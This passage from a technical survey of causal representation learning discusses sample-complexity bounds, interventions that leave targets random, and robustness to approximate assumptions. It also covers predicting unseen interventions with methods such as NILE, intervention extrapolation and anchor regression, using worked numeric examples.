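where D rescales the columns, r is the largest number of active variables in any interventional environment, and ≲ leaves out a constant factor. The norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Four times as much data roughly halves the bound. With the same probability, the estimated graph is exactly right if every nonzero causal coefficient is larger than a constant times

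√(d² log(pn) / n).

Doubling the number of latent variables therefore takes about four times as many samples.

These simple forms omit factors that can be large. In the full theorem, the second expression is multiplied by the cube of the ratio between the largest and smallest nonzero eigenvalues of the covariance matrices. If that ratio is 10, the smallest coefficient that the theorem covers becomes 1,000 times larger, and offsetting this takes a million times more data. Nearly parallel columns of B raise the smallest covered coefficient further. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so the estimator may do much better in practice.

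The number of samples needed also depends on the gap between the ratios of noise variances, though the published bound has no term for this gap. If the variances of two Gaussian noise terms change by factors that differ by 1%, then even someone who observed the noise terms directly would need about 320,000 samples at each noise scale for the difference to reach twice its standard error. The constant in the bound must therefore depend on the gap.

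For the mixing matrix, however, the bound is pessimistic. With no observation noise, every sample in environment 1 lies in the space spanned by b₄, b₅ and b₆. If the noise terms in the causal model have continuous distributions, three samples are enough to determine that space exactly. The first two steps therefore need very little data when the model is exactly true, and sampling error affects only the estimate of the graph.

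If the observations are noisy, with an independent error in each measurement, the covariance matrix has full rank in every environment. All the column spaces are then the same, so their intersections provide no information. One would have to keep only the directions with large variance and look for approximate intersections. Lee and colleagues include a threshold for counting approximate intersections, and their analysis may be a good start on the noisy problem, but their theorems assume X = BZ exactly.

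The requirement to silence the targets is also strong. Lee and colleagues point to CRISPR experiments that perturb several genes at once. But the latent variables in such a study would be processes involving many genes, and knocking out a few of those genes does not necessarily hold a whole process constant.

The second noise scale may be the easiest requirement to drop. The first two steps supply the latent variables and the targets, so a method designed for observed variables might be able to find the graph if its own assumptions hold.

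### Interventions that leave their targets random

Most real interventions change a variable's distribution without fixing its value. In *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions*, Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) prove that a strongly separating design is no longer guaranteed to be enough for such interventions, even when they are hard.

Their proof uses two latent variables. For example, let Z₁ be Gaussian with variance 1, and let Z₂ := Z₁ + independent Gaussian noise of variance 6. One intervention raises the variance of Z₁ to 4, and another replaces Z₂ with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Under both interventions, Z₁ + 2Z₂ and 2Z₁ − Z₂ are independent, with variances 60 and 10 under the first and 5 and 5 under the second. A model with these combinations as its latent variables, no causal arrow, and one intervention on each therefore fits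 the data perfectly. If the interventions had instead held their targets constant, the data in each environment would have fallen on a line, and the two lines would have given the two columns of B.

This counterexample does not settle whether a logarithmic number of random interventions can ever be enough. It omits observational data. Adding that data would resolve this case, because Squires and colleagues proved that a base environment and one hard intervention per variable are enough in a linear model. Varıcı and colleagues describe the necessary conditions for multi-target interventions as an open problem.

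Their positive result needs d + 1 environments, as many as with single targets, but allows several unknown targets in each. If we write each environment's targets as a row of zeros and ones, d of these rows must be linearly independent. The method works because an intervention on several variables changes the log-density by a sum of contributions, one for each target. If one environment changes Z₁ and Z₂ and another changes only Z₂, subtracting the second change from the first leaves the contribution of Z₁. Since the targets are unknown, the algorithm tries many combinations of environments and keeps those whose gradients span the fewest dimensions. Hard interventions then identify the variables up to order and scale if the causal model has additive noise, while soft ones leave each variable mixed with its ancestors.

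The search takes a lot of computation. For eight latent variables, the set of combinations guaranteed to contain a suitable one has about 300 trillion members, although the algorithm stops as soon as it finds one that works. Varıcı and colleagues tested the method on linear Gaussian models with 100,000 samples per environment and 10 or 50 measured variables. The results below are for hard interventions and 10 measured variables.

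| Latent variables | Mean correlation with the true variables | Arrows expected in the true graph | Average number of arrow errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 7.5 | 3.12 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 14 | 9.70 |

The number of measured variables made little difference. The recovered graph got worse much faster than the correlations suggest. With eight latent variables it was mostly unreliable, even though the theorem guarantees perfect recovery with unlimited data.

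### The sample cost of single-target interventions

The first error bounds in this field concerned single targets. *Sample Complexity of Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Acartürk, Varıcı and colleagues, 2024) studies linear mixing with a base environment and one soft intervention on each latent variable, and allows the causal model to be nonlinear. Its method estimates how the gradient of the log-density changes between environments, and finds the directions in which it changes by checking which eigenvalues of a matrix exceed a threshold. This recovers the ancestral relations, as well as each latent variable up to mixing with its parents.

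To keep the error in the latent variables below ε with probability 1 − δ, the number of samples has to grow as

((1/ε) log(1/δ))⁴.

The error therefore shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times under the bound of Lee and colleagues. Most of this difference comes from the assumptions. Acartürk and colleagues allow any smooth causal model and interventions that leave their targets random, so they have to estimate the gradient of an unknown density. Their theorems work with any consistent estimator of this gradient. The fourth power comes from the kernel-based estimator they chose, the only one they knew of with a finite-sample guarantee, and an estimator that converges faster would improve the rate.

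The number of latent variables matters more than this formula suggests. The threshold has to separate zero from the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of any sum of the environments' matrices, and there is one such sum for each of the 2^d subsets of environments. In simulations with 3, 5 and 10 latent variables, this smallest eigenvalue shrank exponentially as variables were added. The required number of samples grows with the fourth power of the eigenvalue's inverse, so halving the eigenvalue can multiply the requirement by 16.

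Acartürk and colleagues ran these simulations on linear Gaussian models with about 300 to 100,000 samples per environment. How often they recovered the correct graph depended closely on how accurately they estimated the gradients, because a small error can push an eigenvalue across the threshold and change the estimated rank.

*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) estimates the joint distribution of binary latent variables, draws new samples from the estimate, and applies a standard causal discovery method to those samples. The paper proves that this recovers the correct graph as the amount of data grows, provided the number of new samples is in a suitable range.

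### When the assumptions are only approximately true

More data cannot correct a wrong assumption about the mixing function. Identifiability concerns only models that produce exactly the same data. With a finite sample, an estimator must also distinguish between models that produce almost the same data, and their latent variables may be completely different.

Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, show how this can happen. Earlier work had proved that if the latent variables are Gaussian and the mixing function is piecewise linear, the latent variables are identifiable up to a linear transformation. But piecewise linear functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, including one that mixes the latent variables nonlinearly without changing their distribution. For two independent standard Gaussian variables, one such function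 rotates each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin.

Buchholz and Schölkopf used a piecewise linear approximation of this twisting rotation as the true mixing function. The resulting data looked almost exactly like unmixed Gaussian data, so only tiny differences could reveal the twist. They trained a variational autoencoder on the data, initialising it with the true mixing function and its inverse. Training moved it away from this correct solution to a plain rotation or reflection of the data. The network's bias towards simple functions outweighed the weak evidence for the twist, although in theory that evidence identifies the mixing function.

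Other assumptions degrade more gracefully. A local isometry is a function that preserves small distances, like rolling up a sheet of paper without stretching it. If the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian and the mixing function is exactly a local isometry, the latent variables are identifiable up to order and sign. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that this remains approximately true for functions close to a local isometry. If Θ measures the average local stretching, they construct an estimate whose mean correlation with the true variables is at least

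1 − CΘ²,

where C does not depend on the mixing function. The construction chooses, from all the representations that fit the data, the one closest to a local isometry, and then applies independent component analysis. They obtain a similar bound for a linear mixture with a small nonlinear part of size η. Standard algorithms for independent component analysis then recover the linear part with an error proportional to η, and the mean correlation falls short of 1 by at most a constant times η². Halving the nonlinearity therefore reduces the guaranteed shortfall by a factor of four.

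The square arises because, if an estimate equals the true variable plus η times another independent variable of the same variance, its correlation with the true variable is 1/√(1 + η²), or about 1 − η²/2. With η = 0.1, the correlation is 0.995.

The result is not yet a practical method. It assumes that the distribution of the data is known exactly, and Buchholz and Schölkopf say that finding the representation closest to a local isometry is difficult. It also assumes that the latent variables are independent, which rules out causal links between them. However, the first half of the proof, which reduces a near-isometry to a nearly linear mixture, does not need independence. Buchholz and Schölkopf suggest combining this half with methods for learning causal variables under linear mixing.

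Such a combination would require the linear method to tolerate a small nonlinear remainder, which methods that depend on exact ranks do not automatically do. Suppose only Z₄ is active in some environment, and the observations are b₄Z₄ + 0.01cZ₄², where the vector c is not parallel to b₄. The data then lie on a slightly curved line, and their covariance matrix has rank 2 instead of 1. With enough samples, the estimator of Lee and colleagues would detect the second dimension and count a latent variable that does not exist, unless it discarded small eigenvalues. The right cutoff would depend on the size of the nonlinearity, which the researchers would not know.

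## When a model can predict the effect of an unseen intervention

Once a laboratory has recovered its latent variables as well as the data allow, it will usually want to predict the result of an experiment it has not run. Whether it can depends on how the new experiment differs from the old ones.

### Four kinds of unseen intervention

Suppose the laboratory has treated cells with drug P at doses 1 and 2, and with drug Q at dose 1. Each drug shifts the level of one cellular process without holding it at a set value.

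| Unseen intervention | Example | What the model must get right |
|---|---|---|
| New strength | Drug P at dose 5 | The shape of the functions beyond the observed range |
| New combination | Drugs P and Q together | How the two effects combine |
| New target | Drug R, which acts on a third process | Which other processes the third one affects, and how strongly |
| New kind of change | Holding P's process at a constant level | How much of its relation to the outcome is causal, and how much comes from hidden common causes |

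A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For instance, if it treats every dose response as a straight line, it may predict the combined effect of P and Q correctly and still be far off at dose 5. An experiment can also be new in several ways at once, for example by holding a process constant at a level that no drug has produced before.

### When the training data determine the best predictor

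Christiansen and colleagues provide a framework for new strengths and new kinds of change. They assume that the variables X used to predict Y are measured, so there is no unknown mixing function. However, they allow hidden variables H to affect both X and Y, which Bing and colleagues ruled out. There may also be an external variable A, such as the dose of a drug:

X := g(A) + a term that depends on H and noise
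Y := f(X) + a term that depends on H and noise

Interventions act on X or A, but never on Y or H directly.

Several models of this form may fit the same training distribution but imply different effects for the same intervention. The training distribution admits *distribution generalization* to a set of interventions if, for every ε > 0, there is a single predictor whose worst-case error over those interventions is within ε of the lowest possible in every model that fits the training distribution. The predictor has to work in all of these models because the true one is unknown.

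Two properties of an intervention affect whether a model can predict its effect. An intervention is support-extending if it produces values of X outside the training support, and support-reducing otherwise. It is confounding-removing if it makes X independent of H, and confounding-preserving if H still influences X only through the same term as before.

For example, let A and H be independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance 1, and let

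X := A + H
Y := X + H.

The causal function f(x) = x has an average squared error of 1. Ordinary regression gives 1.5X, which lowers the error to 0.5 because a high X is a sign of a high H. Setting X to 4 removes the confounding. The regression then predicts 6, but the average outcome is 4, so its error rises to 5, while the causal function's error stays at 1.

If the intervention instead adds 4 to X, the confounding remains. A high X still indicates a high H, and the best prediction is 1.5X − 2, with an error of 0.5. The causal function is no longer the best predictor, but improving on it requires some knowledge of the shift.

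If the set of interventions includes at least one that removes confounding, the causal function has the lowest possible worst-case error. In the example, every predictor has an error of at least 1 when X is set to 4, and the causal function's error is 1 under every intervention. If the set contains only shifts of limited size, other predictors can have a lower worst-case error than the causal function, as the next section explains.

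Christiansen and colleagues prove that generalization is possible for interventions on X if either all of them preserve the confounding or at least one removes it.

| Intervention on | Values of X produced | What the data and assumptions must determine |
|---|---|---|
| X | Within the training support | f on the training support |
| X | Beyond the training support | f on the training support, and f elsewhere from its values there |
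| A | Within the training support | f on the training support, and g at every old and new value of A |
| A | Beyond the training support | f everywhere, and g at every old and new value of A |

Even determining f on the training support can be difficult. In the example, someone who records only X and Y can't distinguish a causal slope of 1 from a slope of 1.2 with weaker confounding. Data on A resolve this, because A is independent of H and affects Y only through X, which makes it what economists call an instrument. Raising A by one unit raises both X and Y by one unit on average, so the causal slope is 1.

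### Models that agree in training and disagree afterwards

The impossibility results all use the same argument. They exhibit two models that produce identical training data but require different predictions after the intervention.

Proposition 4.7 of Christiansen and colleagues concerns interventions of new strengths. Suppose X lies between −1 and 1 in training and f is only known to be continuous. The functions x and x + c·max(0, x − 1) agree everywhere on that interval, but if an intervention sets X to 2, they give average outcomes of 2 and 2 + c. Any prediction is therefore wrong by at least c/2 in one of the two models, and c can be as large as we like. The alternative z³ in an earlier section matched the true function at only three points, whereas these two functions match on the whole interval, so no number of samples or environments within it can distinguish them.

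Proposition 4.2 concerns a new kind of change. Suppose a clinic starts to set the dose X equal to a severity score H that the training data do not contain. In training,

X := A + H/σ + noise
Y := X + H/σ + noise,

where H/σ and both noise terms have variance 1. The number σ sets the units of the score, and it has no effect on the training data because only H/σ enters the equations. But once the clinic sets X := H, the outcome becomes

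Y = (1 + 1/σ)X + noise.

The best slope is 2 if σ = 1 and 1.1 if σ = 10. Using a slope of 2 when σ = 10 gives an error of 82, compared with a best possible error of 1. The causal slope of 1 gives an error of 2 for every σ, which is always above the best possible error. Knowing f exactly doesn't help, nor does having A as an instrument. The intervention is neither confounding-removing nor confounding-preserving, because it makes X depend on H in a new way.

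Interventions on A pose a similar problem if g is unrestricted, even when f is known to be linear. In the first example, setting A to a value a that never occurred in training gives X = g(a) + H, so the outcome is 2X − g(a). The best prediction depends on g(a), which the training data do not determine. This matters when A is simply a label for the environment, because a new environment has a new label, and g at that label is unknown unless an assumption connects it to its values at the training labels.

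Weaker restrictions on f give approximate guarantees. Suppose f has no slope steeper than K, and no intervention moves X further than δ from the training support. If every intervention removes the confounding, a predictor that equals f on the support has a worst-case error at most 4δ²K² above the best possible. With K = 1 and δ = 0.1, that is 0.04. For confounding-preserving interventions, the bound for a predictor that is optimal in one of the fitting models is

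12δ²K² + 32δK·s,

where s is the standard deviation of the noise in Y. With s = 1 it comes to 3.32, which is more than three times the variance of the noise and therefore not much use.

### Extrapolation by assumption

Predicting exactly beyond the support requires assuming that the values of f inside the support determine its values outside. Christiansen and colleagues base a method called NILE (Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator) on one such assumption. They assume that f may bend within the observed range but continues beyond it as a straight line with the slope it has at the edge.

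Within the range, NILE represents f as a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. It minimises the sum of three terms:

- The squared prediction error.
- λ times the squared part of the errors that A can predict. If the fitted function is the causal one, A should not predict the errors at all.
- A penalty on the curvature of the spline.

NILE uses the smallest λ at which a statistical test no longer detects a relation between A and the errors. With little confounding it is therefore close to ordinary regression. In the simulations, the average λ was 0.015 without confounding and 5.1 with the strongest confounding.

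Christiansen and colleagues prove that an idealised version of NILE approaches the lowest possible worst-case error as the data grows, if the assumptions about f are correct and A is informative enough. In their tests on datasets of 200 samples, a nonparametric method that also used A as an instrument was slightly more accurate than NILE within the observed range, but much less accurate under strong interventions. The true functions were all straight lines beyond that range, so the simulations show how much assuming linearity helps when the assumption holds, but don't test whether it is realistic.

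NILE's linear extrapolation would be inaccurate for many drugs. Suppose the response at the highest tested dose is 3 and is still rising by 2 per unit of dose. NILE predicts 13 for a dose five units higher. If the response levels off just above the tested range, the true value is close to 3, and the researchers could not have foreseen this from their data.

### Extrapolating through latent variables

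In some cases, a model can predict the effect of a much stronger action without extrapolating the outcome function. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, study actions A that influence latent variables Z, which researchers observe only through a mixing function:

Z := M₀A + V
X := g₀(Z)
Y := ℓ(Z) + U.

Here M₀ is an unknown matrix, and V is the natural variation in Z. A hidden common cause may link V and U, but A is independent of both. Together, the actions must be able to move Z in every direction, which requires at least as many actions as latent variables. The aim is to predict the average of Y when A takes a value outside its training range.

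Regressing Y on A is not enough to predict the effect of an unseen intervention. Saengkyongam and colleagues construct two models that have the same average outcome for every A between 0 and 1 but different averages when A is between −3 and −2.

The solution relies on V having full support. Suppose there is one latent variable, Z = A + V, where V is standard Gaussian, and A lies between −1 and 1 in training. Although A never reaches 3, Z sometimes does, so data on Z reveal ℓ at 3 and, in theory, everywhere else. Because Z is linear in A, the distribution of Z when A = 3 can then be predicted.

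If Z were observed, the calculation would have three steps:

1. Regress Z on A to obtain M₀, and take the residuals as V.
2. Fit Y as the sum of a function of Z and a function of V. The function of V absorbs the hidden common cause, and the function of Z is ℓ, up to a constant that the data also determine.
3. For a new action a, average ℓ(M₀a + V) over the values of V.

If ℓ(z) = z², for example, the third step gives an average outcome of 10 at A = 3.

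The guarantee again assumes unlimited data. If A is uniform between −1 and 1, only about 0.4% of the training samples have Z above 3, whereas half of all samples would when A = 3. Such training samples become rarer as the natural variation in Z shrinks, so a batch of very similar cells, which experimenters normally prefer, would make this kind of extrapolation harder.

### Why recovery up to an affine map is enough

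When Z is latent, the same steps work with any features φ(X) = RZ + c, where R is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. Substituting for Z gives

φ(X) = RM₀A + (RV + c).

The new features are still linear in A, with variation that is independent of A. The fitted outcome function becomes ℓ written in terms of these features instead of Z, which exactly compensates for R and c. Learning the sum and difference of two processes instead of the processes themselves therefore doesn't affect the prediction, although it would mislead a biologist looking for a drug target.

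A nonlinear change of scale can make linear extrapolation fail. In the example with one latent variable, suppose a network has learned Z³ instead of Z. The average of Z³ is a³ + 3a when A = a. The best straight-line fit for A between −1 and 1 is 3.6a, which predicts 10.8 at A = 3, where the true average is 36. This kind of extrapolation works with the sum and difference of the latent variables but not with Z³, while element-wise identifiability rules out the sum and difference and allows Z³.

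To find suitable features, Saengkyongam and colleagues require *linear invariance*, which means that the average of φ(X) given A must be a linear function of A plus a constant at every value of A in the training support. They also require φ to be invertible on the observations the model can produce, because otherwise a constant φ would satisfy the condition. They prove that a sufficiently smooth function meets both requirements exactly when it recovers Z up to an affine map. The proof needs technical conditions on g₀ and V, and the support of A must contain an open set, which for a single action means a continuous interval of doses.

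A finite list of doses does not satisfy this condition. Take the features

φ = Z + 0.3 sin(πZ),

which are invertible but not affine in Z. Their average at A = a is a + 0.002 sin(πa), which equals a whenever a is a whole number. This representation therefore passes the test in every environment that sets A to a whole number, however many there are. A continuous range of doses rules it out in theory. But the departure from a straight line is never more than about 0.002, so detecting it would take millions of samples.

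In practice, Saengkyongam and colleagues train an autoencoder with a penalty for violating linear invariance, then apply the three steps above to the learned features.

All their experiments used simulated data. The main ones followed the equations above, and others suggested that the method may tolerate some noise in X. With ten measured variables, two or four latent ones and 1,000 samples, the features were close to an affine map of Z when the actions had strong effects. Autoencoders without the penalty did much worse. To test prediction, they used 10,000 samples and an outcome function that combined a straight line with a sine wave. Extrapolation was almost perfect when A ranged from −1.2 to 1.2 in training, and less accurate for narrower ranges. They also trained on actions between −1 and 1 and tested on actions between −3 and −1, using 2, 4 and 10 latent variables. The error was far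 below that of a network predicting Y directly from A, and similar to that of the same method given the true latent variables.

The assumption that A affects Z linearly still allows some nonlinear effects. If researchers know that a drug acts through the logarithm of its dose, they can use the logarithm as A. The mixing function can also absorb a nonlinear transformation applied to Z as a whole. But if the drug's effect levels off at high doses in some unknown way, researchers cannot tell where from data in the training range.

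### Combinations of known interventions

Ten on/off treatments can be combined in 1,024 ways. In *Intervention Generalization*, Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023) predict the effects of untested combinations by assuming that the distribution of the measured variables is a product of factors, each of which depends on only some of the treatments. The method allows hidden variables and feedback loops as long as the product form holds.

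Suppose that there are three treatments, and one factor depends on treatments 1 and 2 while another depends on treatments 2 and 3. Write p₁₁₀ for the distribution with treatments 1 and 2 on and treatment 3 off. Then

p₁₁₁ ∝ p₁₁₀ · p₀₁₁ / p₀₁₀.

Dividing p₁₁₀ by p₀₁₀ leaves only the effect of switching on treatment 1 while treatment 2 is on. By assumption, treatment 3 does not alter this effect, so multiplying by p₀₁₁ gives p₁₁₁. Six of the eight combinations are enough to determine the other two. Predicting p₁₁₁ requires all seven other combinations if every pair of treatments shares a factor, and even those seven do not determine p₁₁₁ if one factor depends on all three treatments.

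With ten treatments, 11 datasets (one without treatment and one for each treatment alone) are enough if no two treatments share a factor. The factorisation has to come from prior knowledge or a separate method, and the distributions must all have the same support.

Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues tested this on two biological systems. For a network of 11 signalling molecules with four treatments, they trained on five conditions and predicted the other 11. For a simulated network of ten bacterial genes, they trained on 11 conditions and predicted all 45 pairs of interventions. Neither source included the joint interventions they needed, so they fitted simulators to the available data and used the simulators' results as ground truth.

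Their methods did best when the simulator had the product form they assumed, while a model based on a causal graph did best when the simulator used that graph. A standard machine-learning method that predicted the outcome directly from the list of treatments did surprisingly well on the gene network. Its predictions almost matched linear regression's, which suggests that the effects were close to additive. The effects were less additive on the signalling network, and structural assumptions mattered more there.

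### Combining interventions on latent variables

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, extend this reasoning to latent variables. In their framework, an attribute a, such as an environment or a drug, determines the distribution of the latent variables, and a fixed mixing process turns those into data. The central quantity is the attribute potential,

log p(z | a) − log p(z | a₀),

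which compares the latent variables under a with those in a reference condition a₀. If two models agree on all the observed attributes, a transformation of the latent variables converts one into the other. Yi and colleagues prove that the models also agree on an unseen attribute exactly when the same transformation matches their potentials there.

This does not happen automatically. If the map from attributes to distributions is unrestricted, one can change it at the unseen attribute and leave the observed ones alone. Interventions with disjoint targets are a favourable case, because each one replaces different factors of the joint density. Their potentials therefore add up, and the mixing function cancels as it did in the density ratios of an earlier section:

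p(x | both) = p(x | first) · p(x | second) / p(x | neither).

Every term on the right is a distribution of observed data, so the laboratory can predict this kind of combination without recovering the latent variables or the causal graph. It only has to know that the targets are disjoint and that each intervention leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) also connects combining perturbations to causal representation learning, treating the perturbations as interventions with unknown targets. It extends its argument to several perturbations, again provided their targets do not overlap.

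If the targets do overlap, the formula may be wrong. Suppose a latent variable is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, one treatment raises its mean to 1, and another halves its variance. The formula gives a mean of 0.5 for the two together. But if the first treatment adds 1 to the variable and the second then shrinks it towards zero, the mean is 0.71. If the shrinking comes first, the mean is 1. All three versions fit the data on the separate treatments perfectly.

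Estimating the ratio can also take a lot of data. If two treatments each raise a different one of two independent standard Gaussian variables by 3, the data under both treatments together are centred where both variables equal 3. In the data on either treatment alone, only about one sample in 740 has the other variable above 3.

Yi and colleagues also allow interactions between treatments. If the log-density contains only effects of single treatments and of pairs, then data on no treatment, each treatment alone and each pair determine the distribution under every larger combination. For ten treatments, this requires 56 datasets instead of 1,024.

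A similar argument applies to new treatment strengths when the potentials depend linearly on known features of the treatment. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) studies a case in which each perturbation shifts the mean of the latent variables by an amount proportional to its dose. Data from no treatment, dose 1 of drug P, and dose 1 of drug Q then determine the result of combining dose 3 of P with dose 2 of Q. They do not determine the effect of drug R, because no combination of doses of P and Q represents it.

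The theory requires every condition to give positive density to the same latent values. It does not cover interventions that set a variable to a constant, because the density ratios used here are not defined for them. Those interventions made latent variables easy to recover in the previous section, so a laboratory may need different experiments for recovering the variables and for predicting combinations.

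### Why new targets require the causal graph

Predicting the effect of an intervention on a new target requires knowing which variables will respond. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* argues that recovering the latent variables does not by itself show which ones will respond. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) likewise treats the effect of an unobserved intervention as a separate identification question, and the answer depends on the available distributions and on assumptions about the graph.

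Suppose that a laboratory has recovered three latent variables exactly, and all its interventions act on Z₁. The true model is a chain in which all the noise is Gaussian with variance 1:

Z₂ := Z₁ + noise
Z₃ := Z₂ + noise.

A rival model reverses the arrow between Z₂ and Z₃:

Z₃ := Z₁ + noise with variance 2
Z₂ := ½Z₁ + ½Z₃ + noise with variance ½.

Both models imply the same joint distribution of Z₂ and Z₃ for every value of Z₁, so they fit the data equally well no matter how many environments change Z₁ or by how much. But if Z₁ has mean zero and a new drug sets Z₂ to 5, the average of Z₃ becomes 5 in the true model and stays at 0 in the other.

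A single experiment on Z₂ would reveal the direction of the arrow, but then Z₂ would no longer be a new target. Without that experiment, the direction has to come from prior knowledge or from assumptions about the mechanisms. For example, Montagna and Locatello's method can find it if the noise in every variable changes between environments while the mechanisms stay fixed.

The laboratory also has to know where the new drug acts. Even a model of the cell with the correct graph can't predict the effect of drug R if nobody knows which process R affects. If R pushes that process outside its observed range, the prediction requires the same assumptions about extrapolation as a prediction for a new strength.

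Even a correct graph and a known target may not be enough to predict an intervention's effect when there are hidden common causes. *Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions* (2026) points out that two models with the same graph and the same observed distribution can predict different effects for the same intervention. In the example with X, Y and H, causal slopes of 1 and 1.2 both fit if there is no data on A, but setting X to 10 gives an average outcome of 10 with the first slope and 12 with the second.

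## Guarantees for a restricted range of new environments

The causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error when interventions can be arbitrarily strong, but most real changes are moderate. When a hospital buys a new scanner, for example, its images change by a limited amount. Several methods therefore guarantee a small error only within a stated range of new environments, where they can predict better than the causal predictor.

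### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues developed anchor regression for linear models in which an external variable A, called the anchor, shifts the other variables. The anchor can be a measured quantity such as a dose, or simply a label for the environment. Suppose all variables have mean zero, and let r = Y − bᵀX be the prediction error with coefficients b. Regressing r on A splits it into a part r_A that A predicts and a remainder. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

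E[(r − r_A)²] + γE[r_A²].

At γ = 1, the method is ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that vary with the anchor. As γ grows without limit, the method removes every error that A can predict. If A is also an instrument that moves X in every direction, the solution approaches the causal coefficients. Standard software is enough to compute the solution, by multiplying by √γ the part of each variable that A predicts and then running least squares.

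Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that for any b, this objective equals the largest average squared error over a set of shifted environments. If the matrix M holds the direct effects of A, the set contains every shift v with

vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ,

where ⪯ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. The shifts therefore act only in directions in which A moved the system during training. With a single anchor, they can be up to √γ times as large as a typical training shift.

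One of the paper's examples has a hidden variable H and an anchor that is 1 or −1 with equal probability:

X := A + H + noise
Y := X + 2H + noise.

H and both noise terms are Gaussian with variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1, and anchor regression gives 1 + 2/(2 + γ). If a new environment replaces A with a constant t, a coefficient b has the error

5 − 4(b − 1) + (2 + t²)(b − 1)².

| Method | Coefficient | Error in training | Error at t = 1.8 | Error at t = 5 |
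|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 2 | 4.00 | 6.24 | 28.0 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 14.3 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With γ = 5, the guarantee covers shifts up to √5 (about 2.24), and the error over that range is at most 4.43. The causal coefficient has a larger error than this at every t in the range. It becomes the better choice only when t exceeds 3.46.

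Unlike most invariance methods, anchor regression allows the anchor to act on Y or on hidden variables. Suppose A shifts H instead of X in the example, so that H := A + noise and X := H + noise. As γ grows, the coefficient now approaches 3, whose error is 5 for any shift t of H in a new environment. The causal coefficient is still 1, but its error is 5 + 4t², or 105 at t = 5. The robust coefficient therefore differs from the causal one, and someone who doesn't know what the anchor acts on cannot interpret the coefficient of 3 as a causal effect.

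Comparing the two ends of the path also helps check whether the coefficients are causal. If the solutions for γ = 0 and γ → ∞ agree, all the solutions in between are the same. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that these shared coefficients are causal, provided that the anchors act on every predictor, the causal graph has no loops and no dependence cancels out by coincidence. In the first version of the example, the coefficients at the two ends are 2 and 1, so the check fails, as it should when there is a hidden common cause.

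### Directions that the training environments did not vary

Anchor regression makes no promise about shifts in new directions. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, work out the best that any method could do there. They assume that

X := shift + η
Y := βᵀX + ξ,

where each environment has its own distribution of shifts. The noise terms η and ξ may depend on each other because of hidden causes, but their joint distribution never changes. One training environment has no shift.

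The data determine the causal coefficients β only along the directions in which the training environments shifted X. For example, suppose there is one predictor X with variance 1, and no environment shifted it. Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1 and a residual variance of 1. The causal effect could be 1 with no confounding, or −1 with a hidden common cause that accounts for the difference. Both versions fit the data exactly. If a new environment adds a to X, a predictor with slope b has the error

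1 + (1 − b)² + a²(β − b)².

Since β could be anything, the worst case is infinite unless the researcher sets a limit C on its size. With that limit, the last term becomes a²(C + |b|)² in the worst case. The table shows the best slope for C = 2.

| Shift a | Best slope b | Its worst-case error | Worst-case error of least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
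| 2 | 0 | 18 | 37 |

Using X reduces the error in the unshifted environment by at most 1, whatever the new shift is. But if the causal effect has the opposite sign to b, using X adds an error that grows with a². Once a exceeds 0.71, the possible harm outweighs the benefit and the best slope is zero. The worst-case error still grows with a at zero slope, because Y itself may respond to the shift by up to 2a in an unpredictable direction.

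Kostin and colleagues derive the general version. Let β_S be the part of β that the data determine, and let the matrix R span the new directions. The worst-case error of coefficients b is then

error without a shift + γ(β_S − b)ᵀM(β_S − b) + γ′(K + ‖Rᵀb‖)².

M describes the shifts in familiar directions, γ and γ′ are the squared sizes of the familiar and new shifts, and K is the largest possible length of the undetermined part of β. If γ′ is zero, the last term disappears and the data determine the whole expression, even if they do not determine β. Anchor regression covers this case. If γ′ is large, the best predictor has Rᵀb = 0, so it does not use the new directions, and its worst-case error grows in proportion to γ′.

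The number of environments matters here because an environment that shifts only the mean of X adds at most one direction. If X has 100 dimensions, ten such environments and an unshifted one leave at least 90 dimensions undetermined. A single environment that randomly shifts every variable independently could cover all 100.

In simulations, Kostin and colleagues used 15 variables and seven training environments, which shifted X in six directions. When new shifts stayed within those six directions, anchor regression's error levelled off as the shifts grew, while least squares' error kept rising. When they added shifts in two new directions, every method's error rose linearly with γ′, but much faster for anchor regression and least squares than for the predictor designed for the worst case.

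They also used measurements of 622 genes in 162,751 single cells. They picked 28 genes that were always active and predicted each one from the three genes most strongly related to it. Each training set contained 10,691 untreated cells and 20 cells in which the experimenters had suppressed one of the three predictor genes. In the test sets, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from interventions on the other two predictor genes, and the rest came from the same intervention as in training. That made 12 combinations of training and test data for each of the 28 genes.

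When the test data contained no new directions, anchor regression was among the best methods, but it did worse than least squares once a third of the test cells came from new interventions. The worst-case predictor did better than both, and its advantage grew with the share of new interventions. This result is encouraging because gene expression may not follow the linear model. However, the researchers had to choose the limit on the undetermined effects, setting K to 1, and how conservative the method's predictions are depends directly on that number.

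### Treating environments as random draws

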